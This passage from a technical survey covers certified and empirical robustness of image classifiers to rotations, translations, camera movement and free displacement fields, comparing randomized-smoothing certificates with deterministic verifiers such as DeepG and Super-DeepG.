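On a CIFAR-10 image, a random field that shifts each pixel independently has a norm of about σ√(2 × 1,024), or 45σ. The certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. The network therefore votes on copies that are about 12 times as far from the original as the largest deformation the certificate could cover.

The ratio grows with the width of the image and reaches about 83 for a photograph 224 pixels wide. Certifying such a photograph against a uniform half-pixel shift would take a radius of 112 and a σ of at least 29 pixels. Neighbouring pixels would then come from unrelated parts of the picture. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) points to a similar problem with dimension when smoothing must protect against ℓ∞-bounded pixel noise.

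Alfarra and colleagues tried very large random shifts. With σ = 0.9, or 14.4 pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was still 41.8 per cent at a radius of 10. On MNIST, the same setting gave 11.5 per cent at a radius of 1, which is close to guessing.

The likely reason is that independent shifts of 14 pixels scramble the shapes in a picture but leave its overall mix of colours roughly intact. Alfarra and colleagues also suggest that colour helps explain the large radii on some CIFAR-10 images. A network with such a certificate may be recognising blue backgrounds instead of aeroplanes, which would explain both its stability and its modest accuracy.

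### Fewer numbers, larger movements

The certificate covers larger displacements if the random changes affect only a few parameters. A translation has two, its horizontal and vertical distance. If the program draws one random translation per copy, a radius of 2 pixels covers moving the whole picture by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-10, that is about 32 times as far as the free-field certificate allows.

The second form of *DeformRS* applies this idea to several families of movements. For rotation, the program draws the angle uniformly between −λ and λ and certifies all angles up to λ(pA − pB). The table gives the best certified accuracy over several amounts of randomness, using networks trained separately for each movement.

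| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 96.9% (up to 30°) | 91.8% (up to 10°) | 39% (up to 10°) |
| Change of size | 98.7% (up to 20%) | 90.3% (up to 20%) | 42.8% (up to 15%) |
| Translation up to 5 pixels | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |

Certified accuracy for rotations on ImageNet is low mainly because the smoothed network is inaccurate even on upright photographs. One version classified 40 per cent of them correctly and had a certified accuracy of 39 per cent for rotations up to 10 degrees. Better training could therefore raise certified accuracy considerably without any change to the theorem.

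An affine field combines all these movements with shearing, which slants the picture. It has six parameters:

horizontal shift = an + bm + e

vertical shift = cn + dm + f,

where n and m are the coordinates of the pixel. A network trained on random affine fields can receive certificates for combined movements. For rotations up to 10 degrees together with size changes up to 20 per cent and translations of about 4 or 5 pixels, its certified accuracy was 79.8 per cent on MNIST and 50.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.

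Affine fields keep straight lines straight, so they can't bend one stroke of a digit. To allow gentle bending, Alfarra and colleagues also build fields from cosine waves. They keep only the four lowest-frequency terms for each direction, for eight parameters in total. The deformations look like ripples in photographs and like variations in handwriting on digits.

The cosine fields that the certificate covers are hard to describe in pixels, and Alfarra and colleagues show sample images instead. At a radius of 0.2 in the eight parameters, their detailed results give certified accuracies of up to 91.7 per cent on MNIST and 69.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The main text again gives a different figure for CIFAR-10, 80 per cent.

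The cosine family describes each field with eight numbers, too few for a field that changes direction every few pixels, as many adversarial fields do. An attacker who can move pixels freely can therefore choose a tiny, irregular field outside that family. The free-field certificate covers such a field if its norm is small enough, but it covers almost no visible movement.

### The image that arrives is already resampled

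All these guarantees concern the sum of two fields, the attacker's τ and the random η. The program reads the clean image once, at the positions p + τ(p) + η(p), to produce x^(τ+η). A deployed system receives only x^τ, already a grid of pixels, and has to deform that grid again, which gives (x^τ)^η rather than x^(τ+η).

Leaving interpolation error aside, the second procedure reads the clean image at

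p + η(p) + τ(p + η(p)).

The attacker's shift is now the field's value at the displaced position instead of at p. The two values are the same for a uniform shift but usually differ for a free field.

The seven-pixel row from the earlier examples, with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, shows the difference. The attacker moves the reading point of pixel 3 half a pixel to the right and leaves the others alone. The random field then moves the reading point of pixel 3 one pixel to the right. In the theorem, the shifts add up, so the program reads the clean row at position 4.5 and gets 0.65. The deployed system reads pixel 4 of the received row, which the attacker left unchanged, and gets 0.5.

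Interpolation causes a further error, even for a uniform shift. The one-pixel stripes from the earlier section are an extreme case. A classifier could output "stripes" if the light and dark columns differ in brightness by at least 0.05, and "blank" otherwise. Shifting the clean pattern sideways by a fraction t of a pixel gives the columns values of t and 1 − t, which differ by less than 0.05 for only one shift in twenty.

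With random translations of σ = 2 pixels, the classifier therefore labels about 95 per cent of the copies "stripes", and the theorem gives a certified radius of 2 × 1.645, or about 3.3 pixels. But if an attacker shifts the picture by half a pixel and saves the file, the system receives uniform grey. Every displaced copy of that file is also grey, and the classifier labels them all "blank", so the theorem, though correct, does not describe this system.

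Alfarra and colleagues certify only against an attacker who changes the parameters of a deformation, which they acknowledge is more relaxed than certifying against changes to the input image itself. This form of certification suits image simulators and generative models, where an attacker may control settings such as an angle. Alfarra and colleagues also warn that most of the methods they compare with use a different threat model, so the higher percentages for their own method do not show an improvement in the same guarantee.

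The difficulty largely disappears for point clouds, which describe an object as a list of positions in space. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to networks that classify point clouds. Point clouds have no pixel grid, so they need no interpolation. If the attacker moves each point freely and the system then adds a random shift, the two shifts add together. The dimension problem remains, however, and Pérez and colleagues say it limits certificates for free movement to imperceptible changes.

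### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, dealt with resampling before *DeformRS* appeared. They consider rotations and translations, whose parameters add up except for interpolation. If the attacker rotates an image by the angle γ and the system rotates it again by a random angle β, the error is

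(image rotated by γ, then by β) − (image rotated once by γ + β).

The method bounds the ℓ2 norm of this error by a number E and then smooths twice. The outer vote is over random rotations. For each rotation, an inner vote over pixel noise ensures that an error of norm at most E cannot change the label. With 200 rotations and 10,000 noisy copies of each, a certificate takes about two million runs of the network.

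Finding E is difficult when the system has only the received image. Each received pixel is a weighted average of up to four original pixels, so Fischer and colleagues work backwards to a range of possible values for each original pixel. They repeat the calculation to narrow these ranges, then bound the error over every original image whose pixels fall within them.

A system can use this method to prove that its answer on a received image is the same one it would have given on the unseen original. On MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right 82 per cent of the time, and the proof also succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. For translations of up to one pixel in each direction, the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time and the proof succeeded for 59 per cent. The proofs took about 25 seconds per image for rotations and 34 for translations.

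For larger images, Fischer and colleagues estimate E from a sample of other pictures. On ImageNet, one choice of E gave a certified accuracy of 19 per cent for rotations up to 10 degrees. Their tests showed that this E was sufficient for at least 97 per cent of images. To save time, they checked only ten random attack angles per sample, so the certificate formally covers random rotations but not ones an attacker chooses.

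In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) avoid rotating the received image a second time. Their program rotates the clean image to closely spaced angles and certifies each rotated version against pixel noise. It then calculates an upper limit on the pixel distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest sampled one. If this limit is smaller than every certified noise radius, the proof also covers the angles in between. The proof applies to the resampled image that the system receives, because the system only adds pixel noise to that image.

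For ImageNet rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 30.4 per cent. The same smoothed classifiers were 37.8 per cent accurate under the strongest attacks tried, so their true accuracy under attack lies between the two figures. An ordinary network had no proof of robustness but was about as accurate under such attacks, at 37.0 per cent, and classified 74.4 per cent of unattacked photographs correctly.

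Their translation certificates cover shifts by whole pixels but not by fractions of a pixel. The program rounds each shift to the nearest pixel and fills the edges by reflection, so two translations add up exactly. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 50 per cent for distances up to 100 pixels.

Neither approach works for free displacement fields. Li and colleagues space their samples along one parameter, but a displacement field on a digit image has 1,568 parameters. Fischer and colleagues' method requires the attacker's and the system's movements to add up with only a small error, and independent random shifts violate this condition.

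Hao and colleagues later extended smoothing to transformations such as zoom blur, which do not combine into a single transformation of the same kind when repeated. They train a second network to imitate the transformation and add random noise inside that network. Their certificate applies to the imitation, which they argue differs too little from the real transformation to matter in practice. *General Lipschitz* (2023) returns to transformations that do combine into a single one of the same kind.

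*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces pixel noise with artificially generated viewpoints of radar images. It reports higher accuracy than pixel-noise smoothing under various attacks, but attack tests do not provide a certificate. As of late 2026, no smoothing method appears to certify robustness to free fields for a system that has only the resampled image, except where the pixel changes are small enough for an ordinary noise certificate.

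### Whether a statistical guarantee is enough

Smoothing can handle large networks and, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, does not depend on how a network is built. It needs only the network's outputs, although a single certificate may require tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

Engineers of safety-critical systems can still reject randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues, whose verifier is meant for runway detection, rule it out because it lacks "the deterministic and sound guarantees we require". A sound method never certifies a false statement, whereas a smoothing program with a failure probability of 0.001 might issue up to ten unjustified certificates in 10,000, with no way to identify them.

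The sampling risk can be greatly reduced with little loss of radius. In the earlier example with 90,000 matching votes, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 2.02 to 2.00 pixels. If a small sampling risk were the only objection to smoothing, it would be hard to justify ruling the method out while accepting the other small risks of a complex machine.

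A more serious problem is that the certificate doesn't cover the original network. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes how smoothing turns the original model into a new classifier and certifies that one. An aircraft relying on the certificate would therefore have to run the new classifier, which takes a vote over many random copies of every camera frame. The classifier also has to abstain when the votes are too close, and a landing system would need a safe response when that happens.

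The assumptions behind a certificate can matter more than its stated confidence. The individual certificates of Fischer and colleagues hold with 99 per cent confidence, but on ImageNet they depend on an error bound that may fail for up to 3 per cent of images. Software errors are another risk. Fischer and colleagues corrected several of their results after publication because two of the researchers behind *TSS* had found a bug in the code. Deterministic methods do not remove this risk, because formal verifiers also have bugs and rounding errors.

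Fischer and colleagues also distinguish certified accuracy measured on test images from a proof about the image a system has just received. Certified accuracy helps a manufacturer estimate how often the system will be right, but only the proof can be used to decide, during operation, whether to rely on the current answer. They warn that regulators who misunderstand which property a method certifies could approve an unsafe system.

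## Certificates for rotation, scaling and camera movement

Most recent work on certified geometric robustness covers transformations with only a few parameters. A rotation has one parameter, its angle, a translation has two, and camera movement has six, three for rotation and three for translation. A free displacement field on a 32 by 32 image has 2,048. Deterministic verifiers can now certify some networks for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but those certificates do not cover free displacement fields, however small the displacements.

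The number of parameters matters because a verifier can split each parameter's range into pieces and prove robustness separately for every combination of pieces. The proofs are easier when the pieces are small, because pixel values then change almost linearly and the possible images are nearly identical. Splitting a 60-degree range of rotations into one-degree pieces requires 60 proofs, and six parameters with 60 pieces each require about 47 billion. Even halving the range of every number in a free field would require 2^2048 proofs. Engineers can also state requirements for rotation or camera movement in degrees or metres, which is harder to do for a free field.

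### How DeepG bounds a rotating pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, the method on which several later verifiers build. For each pixel, it looks for two straight lines that enclose the pixel's value at every angle θ in a piece of the range:

a + bθ ≤ pixel value at angle θ ≤ c + dθ.

DeepG finds the lower line in three steps. It first samples some angles, computes the pixel's value at each, and uses a linear program to find the line that lies on or below all the samples and as close to them as possible on average. In the paper's example, an MNIST digit turns by up to 45 degrees, and one of its pixels has these values:

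| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best line is 1.07 − 0.9θ, which touches the first and last samples. It isn't yet a valid lower bound, because at an angle of zero its value is 1.07, which is brighter than white.

The second step limits how far the line can rise above the true curve between and beyond the samples. DeepG calculates a number L, the fastest rate at which the gap between line and curve can change with the angle. If the gap at the midpoint of an interval of width w is g, then the gap anywhere in that interval is at most

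g + Lw/2.

DeepG computes this limit for several intervals, splits the one with the highest limit, and repeats until the answer is within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the tolerance is 0.02 and the worst gap is between 0.08 and 0.10.

In the third step, DeepG lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9θ. This line is below the curve at every angle in the range, including those DeepG did not sample. DeepG finds the upper line the same way, except that it raises the line in the third step. It then passes both lines for every pixel to a network verifier, in this case DeepPoly.

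Balunović and colleagues compared these lines with simple intervals, which give each pixel a lowest and a highest value. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent of the correctly classified images and intervals certified 7.1 per cent. For translations of up to two pixels in each direction, the rates were 77 per cent for DeepG and zero for intervals.

The DeepG paper also tested linear bounds on each separate operation in the transformation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For translations of only a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14 per cent of images, compared with 90 per cent for DeepG, because the errors from each operation accumulate. DeepG avoids this by treating the pixel value as a single function of the angle.

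The network's training mattered as much as the bounds. For the two-pixel translations, DeepG certified 12 per cent of images for an ordinary MNIST network and 46.5 per cent for one trained on randomly shifted digits. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised this to 77 per cent. A random attack succeeded on 4 per cent of images without the adversarial training and 1 per cent with it, so most of the gain came from making the network easier for DeepPoly to analyse.

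DeepG also worked on a CIFAR-10 residual network with 312,000 units, nearly three times as many as the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues certified against free fields. It certified 91.1 per cent of correctly classified images for rotations of up to two degrees. The network analysis took almost nine minutes per image on average.

### Tighter bounds and finer pieces

A straight line fits badly where a pixel's value rises and then falls. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* presents PWL, which uses two lines on each side of the curve so that each bound can bend. On a small convolutional network, without splitting the range of angles, this raised the share of MNIST images certified for rotations of up to 10 degrees from 20 to 48 per cent.

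The benefit shrinks when the pieces are small, because the curve is then almost straight. In a CIFAR-10 test that combined slight rotation with slight shearing, PWL certified 66 per cent of images and DeepG 54.2 per cent. But PWL used a more exact network verifier, which certified 65 per cent with single lines, so the extra lines accounted for only one point of the gain.

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps DeepG's single lines but computes them much faster by replacing the linear program with a direct calculation. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it slightly would bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point, calculates the best slope through it and keeps the best line.

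Super-DeepG also replaces the repeated splitting in DeepG's second step, where the location of each split depends on the result of the previous one. It cuts the range into equal slices at the start and bounds them all at once. On MNIST, the gap between line and curve changes by at most about half the brightness range per degree, so 247 slices per degree limit the remaining uncertainty to about 0.001. A graphics processor can do these calculations for all pixels in parallel.

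The table gives results for 100 test images from each collection. TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 categories.

| Images and movement | Correct when unmoved | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
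| CIFAR-10, scaling within 1% | 79% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation within 5° | 59% | 18% | – | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling within 2% | 59% | 36% | – | 4.34 s |
| TinyImageNet, shearing within 2% | 59% | 48% | – | 3.16 s |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG was 526 times faster than DeepG, and it certified every digit the network classified correctly. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG, which cannot use one, ran on an ordinary processor. With ten sampled angles instead of a thousand, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and certified the same 65 per cent.

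The certificates have improved less than the running times. Cohen and colleagues report shares of all test images, whereas the 2019 figures were shares of correctly classified ones. Converted to the 2019 measure, the CIFAR-10 result is 65 out of 74, or 87.8 per cent, the same rate that Balunović and colleagues reported for the same rotations. On MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 86 to 98 per cent when the rotations were cut into pieces of one degree instead of six, but DeepG reached the same rates with the same pieces. Super-DeepG's contribution is to make such fine cutting fast enough to be practical.

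For some methods, cutting finer helps only up to a point. FGV, a verifier that relies on intervals, is fast on networks trained for it. On such an MNIST network, it certified 94.2 per cent of images for rotations within 30 degrees, taking 0.002 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified about as many at 0.17 seconds per image. But on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV's rate stopped rising at 23 per cent, even though Cohen and colleagues used up to ten million pieces per image, which took 443 seconds.

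Another approach works on much larger networks because it doesn't compute bounds on pixels or internal units. It treats the classifier's margin as an unknown function of a few transformation parameters and searches for the function's minimum. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* does this for combinations of movements, without needing access to the network's internals. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) applies the approach to ImageNet networks as large as ResNet-152, as well as to vision transformers and video classifiers.

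Their method searches along a single curve through the parameter space, which reduces a search in several dimensions to one. It then estimates how quickly the margin can change along the curve. If the estimate is too low, the search can miss the worst case and wrongly report that the network is robust. The paper gives conditions that rule this out. In the paper's tests on a large set of benchmarks, the method gave no wrong results even when those conditions did not hold. Cohen and colleagues still class it as unsound and do not consider it suitable for their purpose.

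Other work covers more kinds of movement. For example, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers networks that steer a system using camera images. It allows several objects in the view to change in different ways, but these changes are still described by a short list of parameters.

### Camera movement and flat scenes

When a camera turns or travels, the picture changes in ways that rotation, scaling and shearing cannot reproduce. A square road sign seen from the side becomes a trapezium, because its far edge looks shorter. If the surface is flat, a homography describes the change exactly. This is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, and for the horizontal coordinate it has the form

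u = (h₁u₀ + h₂v₀ + h₃) / (h₇u₀ + h₈v₀ + h₉),

where (u₀, v₀) is a point in the first view. The vertical coordinate has the same denominator, which accounts for distance from the camera. For rotation, scaling and shearing, the denominator is always 1.

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues published the first formal verification method for homographies. They work at Joby Aviation, an electric aircraft developer, and Safe Intelligence, a neural network verification company. They express each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement and enclose that function with the two-line bounds of PWL.

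The denominator makes this harder because it can reach zero, where the formula is undefined. When a camera turns sideways, this happens only beyond about 72 degrees, far outside the tested range. The paper's version of PWL is also faster than the original. For five-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, it cut the time to compute bounds from 910 to 99 seconds per image.

The method assumes that engineers know the lens's distortion, that the scene is flat, and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the camera moves. Road signs, road markings and runways roughly fit this description. The scene does not need to be flat if the camera only turns on the spot, because the viewpoint stays the same.

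A moving camera also captures areas outside the original frame, which a method with only one picture has to fill in. Durand and colleagues usually fill them with black, but they also tried mirroring the picture. Neither matches what a real camera would record. On CIFAR-10, for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees, they certified 34 per cent of images with black filling and 42 per cent with mirrored filling.

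The tests used networks from an annual verification competition and 100 images from each of three collections, one of which contains German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images certified for each movement on its own, with turns of up to five degrees and travel of up to one metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting the picture) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
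| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Travel forwards | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Travel sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Travel vertically | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues conclude that these networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement. They may be right, but the table counts the images for which the verifier proved robustness, which doesn't directly measure vulnerability. No MNIST run timed out, so whenever the proof failed for a correctly classified digit, the verifier had found an image within its bounds that the network misclassified. However, the bounds also include images that no camera movement would produce, and some of the failures may come from those.

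The large pieces make this more likely. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy for large movements is to cut the range into smaller intervals, and Super-DeepG's results show how much this can help. The rates Durand and colleagues report for yaw on MNIST fall from 76 per cent for a range of one degree to 25 per cent for five degrees and zero for ten.

They explain the better rates for roll and sideways travel by saying that these movements amount to a plain rotation and a plain shear, which networks often see in training. But by their formulas, vertical travel is equally simple, since it only stretches the picture vertically, and just 24 per cent of CIFAR-10 images passed. Whether a movement involves perspective therefore cannot fully explain the rates. The size of the change matters too, and how much a metre of travel changes the picture depends on the camera's assumed height above the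 surface.

The traffic-sign networks received no certificates. Only 178 of roughly 600 runs timed out, so time limits explain just part of this. Replacing the black filling with a mirrored picture did not change the result. Durand and colleagues point to earlier evidence that these networks are also not robust to pixel noise, so the cause may be weak networks more than any special difficulty with perspective.

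Their runway case study uses a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. They chose it as a low-criticality application. The network was not trained for robustness, and only 16 per cent of test images were certified against camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent against turns of one degree.

On an approach, moving the camera by ten centimetres can change the image very little. If a level camera 100 metres above the ground moves sideways by that distance, a point on the ground that appears 500 pixels below the horizon moves by half a pixel. Such a change is imperceptible, yet the verifier could not prove most answers stable even against this one regular kind of deformation. The study does not establish how often such a movement changes the classifier's answer.

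All these tests vary one movement at a time, but an aircraft's camera turns and travels at once. Separate certificates for two movements do not cover their combination, and Bounja and Sakat found that the combined effect is not always the sum of the separate effects. DeepG can bound combinations directly, but it certifies a smaller share of images. On MNIST, it certified 34 per cent of correctly classified images for rotation within 5 degrees combined with scaling within 5 per cent and slight changes in contrast and brightness.

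Cohen and colleagues also want to apply their method to runways, but so far they have certified only classifiers. Their stated next step is to certify models that locate the runway in the picture, as a landing system must.

### Rotation certificates against imperceptible deformations

These certificates help against some changes that people would miss. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that viewers noticed the rotation of a photograph only when it reached about 3.6 degrees. Super-DeepG's certificates extend to 5, 10 or 30 degrees, depending on the image collection, so a certified image is safe from every rotation below the 3.6-degree threshold. Its scaling certificates cover changes of 1 or 2 per cent, which viewers usually miss.

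An attacker who can bend an image has many more options than one who can only rotate it. The rotations of an image form a single curve in the space of all possible images, and a certificate for that curve does not cover a deformation field that moves one stroke of a digit by a tenth of a pixel and leaves the rest in place. For example, on the seven-pixel row from an earlier section, one classifier was right for every translation up to half a pixel but wrong for a free deformation field within the same limit.

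A DeepG proof covers slightly more than the curve, because it holds for every picture between the lower and upper lines. But good lines are close together. In one of DeepG's own tests, with a tolerance of 0.01, the lines were 0.01 apart on average. At a black-and-white edge, a shift of 0.01 pixels already changes a pixel by that much. Tighter bounds make rotations easier to certify and further reduce the accidental protection for pictures off the curve.

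Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that even small rotations can exceed what free-field certificates cover. Their half-pixel limit allows an MNIST digit to rotate by only about two degrees, whereas a 30-degree rotation moves the image's corners by 8.6 pixels in one coordinate. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, half a pixel at the corners corresponds to a rotation of only a quarter of a degree, which is far too small for viewers to notice.

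The two kinds of certificate therefore overlap only near the undeformed image, and someone who wants both guarantees can check both on the same network. Checking both still doesn't cover images that are deformed and rotated at once. For those, Ruoss and colleagues suggest feeding their pixel ranges into DeepG, which corresponds to deforming the image first and then rotating it.

The calculation is simple in principle. Let l be the image in which every pixel has the lowest value that a permitted field can give it, and u the image with all the highest values. Rotation with bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages with nonnegative weights, so raising a pixel in the input can never lower a pixel in the output. For every angle θ and every permitted deformation,

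l rotated by θ ≤ deformed image rotated by θ ≤ u rotated by θ.

DeepG can then fit its lower lines to the rotated l and its upper lines to the rotated u. On the seven-pixel row, with shifts of up to half a pixel, pixel 3 ranges from 0.2 to 0.35 and pixel 4 from 0.35 to 0.65. If a second movement puts the reading point halfway between them, the new value lies between 0.275 and 0.5. Without the deformation, it would be 0.35.

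This extra width is the main difficulty. With free shifts of up to 0.4 pixels, a pixel at a black-and-white edge already has a range 0.4 wide before any rotation. Cutting the angles into finer pieces reduces the error from the rotation but not the width from the free shifts, so the technique that brought MNIST to 98 per cent would help much less. Pixel ranges also ignore any smoothness bound. To use one, the verifier would have to track every pixel's shift as well as the angle. Ruoss and colleagues did not test the combination, so nobody knows how many images could be certified.

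## How geometric changes reach deployed systems

Accidental shifts too small for people to notice can change an image model's output. There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks outside the laboratory. Real attackers mostly use cruder geometric changes than the displacement fields of ADef and stAdv.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how often an arbitrary one-pixel movement, rather than one chosen to cause errors, changes a label. When they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed in 29 per cent of cases for one published version of ResNet-50 and in 20 per cent for another. When they cropped the photograph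 as is usual in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the rates were 14 and 6 per cent. The crop results are a better guide to ordinary use because few systems put small photographs in black frames.

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting a picture would only shift the responses if the network kept them all. Most networks discard some responses between layers. If a filter responds only to an edge exactly at its centre, and the next layer reads only even-numbered positions, then moving an edge from position 10 to position 11 hides it from that layer. In InceptionResNetV2, these steps together keep only one position in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one translation in 3,600. Training on shifted pictures helps, but mainly for pictures that resemble the training images.

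Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera by cropping a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel photograph and then moving the crop, so that a strip of the scene left the picture on one side and a new strip entered on the other. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose predicted label changed under a random shift and under the worst available shift. DINOv2 and open-CLIP are large models trained on huge image collections. AFC is a network designed to ignore shifts in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

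| Network | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| open-CLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 15.8 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 12.3 |

Open-CLIP was no more stable than ResNet-50, despite its huge training set. An attacker who can choose the shift does two to four times as much damage as a random shift would, even with so few shifts available.

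Shifman and Weiss also propose a simple remedy. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. If camera movement shifts the scene by one pixel, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixel values. For DINOv2, this cut the worst-case rate for one-pixel shifts from 6.6 to 1.3 per cent and lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 per cent. The guarantee holds only for whole-pixel shifts, though. A real camera also shifts the scene by fractions of a pixel, which changes the pixel values in every crop.

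### Neighbouring video frames

Video captures the changes that cameras and moving objects make to a picture. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers removed the neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different, about a fifth of the total. The study then tested 45 classifiers, counting a video as correct only if the classifier was right on every remaining frame.

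Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one of the two video collections and by 10 on the other. Even the best classifiers lost 14 and 8 points, respectively. Training a ResNet-50 on frames from the first collection raised its ordinary accuracy from 67.5 to 80.8 per cent, but the drop stayed at 15 points. A network trained against pixel noise did only about 3 points better than others of similar accuracy.

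The worst-frame rule makes rare errors look common. If a classifier had an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each of 20 frames, it would fail on at least one 18 per cent of the time. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, but the example shows that a 16-point drop does not mean 16 per cent of frames are wrong. A system could correct many of these errors by combining its predictions from several frames, unless it must act on a single frame. The frames also differ in blur, lighting and the object's pose, so the study does not isolate the effect of displacement.

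### Newer models that answer questions about images

Models that answer questions about images show similar instability. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted 560 images left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer on 19 per cent of the images for GPT-4o and on 17 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Individual shifts changed 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 per cent of Gemini's.

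These rates probably overstate the effect of a real camera movement. Pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, which left a seam, and the questions came from a test designed to be hard for such models. Hosted models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, even with random sampling turned off.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a small model from the newer Qwen3-VL family. Shifts changed 6.2 per cent of answers, and the answer changed at least once for 16.8 per cent of images. Because 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, accuracy barely moved, and measuring it alone would miss most of the instability. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

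For more recent commercial models, the closest evidence concerns brightness. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that slight exposure changes altered GPT-5.5's answers on 9.6 per cent of science questions and Claude Opus 4.8's on 21.7 per cent. The researchers tested geometric change only on two smaller open models, using medical images rotated by 1.5 to 4 degrees, which is about where viewers begin to notice. For at least half of the pairings of image and type of change, at least one of up to 50 random variants altered the answer. That figure combines rotation with blur and contrast changes, so the share due to rotation is unknown.

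### Turbulent air

Warm air bends light unevenly, which makes distant objects shimmer. *Single Frame Atmospheric Turbulence Mitigation* (2022) approximates this effect by combining a blur that varies across the image with pixel displacements that are correlated across locations. *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models* (2022) simulates the displacements by drawing a random shift for every pixel, smoothing the shifts with a Gaussian filter and multiplying them by a severity factor. The result is a smooth displacement field like those in attack experiments, but it is random rather than chosen to mislead a classifier.

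Turbulence is mainly a problem for long-range cameras, because the same bending of light shifts the picture by more pixels when the field of view is narrow. Suppose turbulence bends the light by 0.003 degrees and the picture is 2,000 pixels wide. A wide-angle camera with a 60-degree view covers 0.03 degrees per pixel, so the picture shifts by a tenth of a pixel. A telephoto camera with a 2-degree view covers 0.001 degrees per pixel, so the same turbulence shifts the picture by three pixels.

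In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tested simulated turbulence on five CLIP-style models using infrared scenes. They did not tune the turbulence to the models, but it still changed the predicted scene for 29 to 37 per cent of images. However, they added it as a pattern that could change pixel values by up to 100 of the 255 brightness steps, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of small displacements. The paper's main attack is a form of pixel noise, a computed brightness pattern added to the image file, and they did not try to produce it with real hot air.

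### Attackers who edit a file

Someone who uploads an image controls every pixel, so they can in principle apply any displacement field. Resizing makes this harder in practice. If a service shrinks a photograph from 1,000 to 224 pixels wide, a shift of half a pixel in the network's input requires a shift of 2.2 pixels in the uploaded file, and the attacker has to know or guess how the service resizes. The attacker also rarely has a copy of the network. They can use trial and error instead, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture.

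The geometric edits seen in practice are often obvious. Video pirates, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters.

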